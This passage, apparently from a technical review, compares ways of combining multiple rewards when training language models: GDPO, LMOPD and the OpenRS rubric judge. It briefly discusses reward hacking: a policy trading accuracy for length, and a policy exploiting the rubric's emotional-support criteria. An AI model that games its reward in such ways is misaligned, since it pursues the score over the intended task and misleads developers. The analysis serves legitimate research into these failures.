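With equal weights, GDPO cut the average answer from 16,300 to 6,200 tokens, but accuracy on three maths competitions fell from 71.1 to 55.9 per cent.

A correct answer of 16,384 tokens scores 1 for correctness and 0.75 for conciseness, and a wrong answer of 4,096 tokens scores 0 and 0.90. Adding the raw scores gives 1.75 and 0.90, which favours the correct answer. GDPO normalises each score separately. If these are the only two responses, the correct answer gets +1 for correctness and −1 for conciseness, and the wrong answer gets the reverse, so both total zero. The 0.15 difference in conciseness then counts as much as the difference between right and wrong.

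Jang and colleagues consider the result consistent with length-driven reward hacking. The result differs from the overoptimisation that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, because the correctness reward could still identify the wrong answers. The problem was how the training method combined the rewards. Giving correctness 25 times the weight of each of the other rewards brought accuracy back to 70.0 per cent.

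### Strict priorities

Jang and colleagues' own method, LMOPD, puts the qualities in a lexicographic order, in which a lower-ranked quality can't compensate for a failure on a higher one. They first trained specialist models for different qualities. The model they wanted to improve, called the student, then wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the system checked each answer in order:

1. If the answer is wrong, the reasoning specialist teaches the student.
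2. If the answer is correct but its reasoning scores below the group's average, the same specialist teaches the student.
3. If it passes both checks but is less concise than average, the conciseness specialist teaches the student.
4. If it passes every check, the student's current predictions serve as the target.

The student learns by adjusting its token probabilities towards those of the chosen specialist. If this adjustment opposes that of a higher-priority specialist, the system removes the opposing part. For example, if the conciseness specialist's adjustment is (1, −1) and the higher-priority reasoning specialist's is (0, 1), the conciseness adjustment becomes (1, 0).

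| Model | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.1 | 0.719 | 0.785 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 55.9 | 0.640 | 0.886 |
| GDPO, 25:1:1 | 70.0 | 0.717 | 0.810 |
| Single gated reward | 73.4 | 0.739 | 0.799 |
| Reasoning specialist | 74.4 | 0.770 | 0.796 |
| LMOPD | 74.5 | 0.772 | 0.798 |

The single gated reward is zero for a wrong answer and the average of the three scores for a correct one. Without any specialists, the model trained on this reward had almost the same conciseness as LMOPD's, and its accuracy was within 1.1 points. All three LMOPD runs had higher accuracy than the single gated-reward run, so the accuracy difference may be real.

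LMOPD's advantage over the gated reward probably doesn't come from the priorities, though. Its scores are almost identical to those of one of its teachers, the reasoning specialist, which Jang and colleagues selected from models trained on reasoning rewards. Most of the advantage was therefore already present in that teacher.

The priorities helped preserve what that teacher had learned. The student kept 95 per cent of the accuracy gain when the system used the ordered checks without removing opposing corrections, but only 30 per cent when it assigned the same specialists at random. Random assignment probably also let the conciseness specialist teach more often. An experiment could separate this effect from that of the priorities only by giving each specialist the same share of answers under both methods.

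With four specialists and five ranked qualities, LMOPD kept 91 per cent of the accuracy gain, but the student became slightly worse than the starting model at checking its work and at reasoning efficiently. Jang and colleagues note that strict priorities can leave the lower-ranked specialists rarely used, because they teach the student only when an answer passes all the earlier checks.

### Written criteria instead of a reward head

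All of these methods need reliable scores to combine. The main current alternative to a learned head is a language-model judge that uses written criteria, often called a rubric. OpenRS has the most direct comparison between the two. Its judge bases the criteria for each pair of responses on how the two differ and on a set of general principles.

During reinforcement learning, OpenRS draws one response from the group at random and compares the others with it, so a group of eight requires seven comparisons instead of 28. Jia and colleagues trained the same policy with three kinds of reward, keeping the training data and other settings fixed.

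| Test | Scalar reward model | OpenRS, scoring single responses | OpenRS, comparing responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.3 | 82.7 | 83.0 |
| IFScale (following many instructions) | 54.8 | 56.2 | 59.0 |
| EQ-Bench (emotional understanding) | 82.2 | 81.6 | 81.2 |
| JudgeMark-v2 (judging writing) | 43.8 | 49.4 | 54.4 |
| Chinese SimpleQA (factual questions) | 78.9 | 77.2 | 79.1 |
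| Average | 68.4 | 69.4 | 71.3 |

Replacing the scalar model with a rubric for single responses raised the average by 1.0 point, and comparing responses added another 1.9. Most of the total gain comes from JudgeMark-v2, and without it the average gain over the scalar model is about one point.

The OpenRS judge also differs from the scalar model in more than the number of scores. It has 235 billion parameters, writes out its reasoning and sees two responses together. Having the same judge give a single overall verdict on each pair would show whether separate criteria matter, but Jia and colleagues didn't test this.

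OpenRS still depends on human preferences, because an automated search revised its general principles to agree better with about 2,000 human-labelled pairs. With the same judge, this revision raised the score on RewardBench 2 from 85.4 to 90.7.

The judge ran on 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45 per cent of the time in each training step, more than generating the responses (33 per cent) or updating the policy (13 per cent). Jia and colleagues say that the judge adds little overhead compared with a scalar model because most scoring can overlap with generation, but they don't report how long the scalar run took.

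The judge also makes errors. The system records "Same" when the judge contradicts itself after the two responses in a pair are swapped. The share of "Same" results rose from about 30 per cent at the start of training to 45 per cent by step 70. Jia and colleagues attribute the high rate to the similarity of responses from one policy, and they filter out prompts that produce too many "Same" results. Smaller judges can also fail on particular tasks. With an 8-billion-parameter judge, OpenRS scored only 26.9 per cent on RewardBench 2's test of precise instruction-following.

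A policy can learn to exploit written criteria too. Jia and colleagues report that their trained policy expressed more emotion and took clearer positions, and suggest that this may be an "aha moment" like those seen in reasoning models. But the principles explicitly include emotional support, surprising insights and memorable phrases, so the policy may just have learned to supply them. It scored one point lower on EQ-Bench than the policy trained with the scalar reward. Tracking people's preferences alongside the rubric score throughout training would help distinguish improvement from reward hacking.

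### The comparison that is missing

GDPO's tool-calling results are the clearest evidence that separate scores can improve a policy when the rewards and data stay the same, although the change in the rewards' relative weights may explain part of the gain. A single score can reproduce the correctness gate. Other comparisons differed in more than the number of scores. Safe RLHF also had better labels, LMOPD learned from a strong specialist, OpenRS used a much more elaborate judge, and the reward models in Huo and colleagues' policy tests differed in backbone and data.

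A controlled experiment would use one judge and one fixed set of criteria to score every response, then train copies of the same policy in five ways. The first copy would train on the judge's single overall score, the second on a fixed weighted sum of the criteria, and the third on a single score with a correctness gate. The other two would use the criteria separately, one with GDPO's normalisation and the other with an adaptive constraint. Each method would need several training runs and the same budget for tuning its weights.

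Researchers could also test reward heads by training a scalar head to predict the weighted sum and a vector head to predict the individual criteria, using the same responses and backbone. People would then compare the policies at several distances from the original model, because overoptimisation may appear only once a policy has moved far from it. If the gated single score did as well as the methods that keep the criteria separate, developers would have little reason to keep the scores separate during policy training, though they could still use separate scores to find faults and choose trade-offs.
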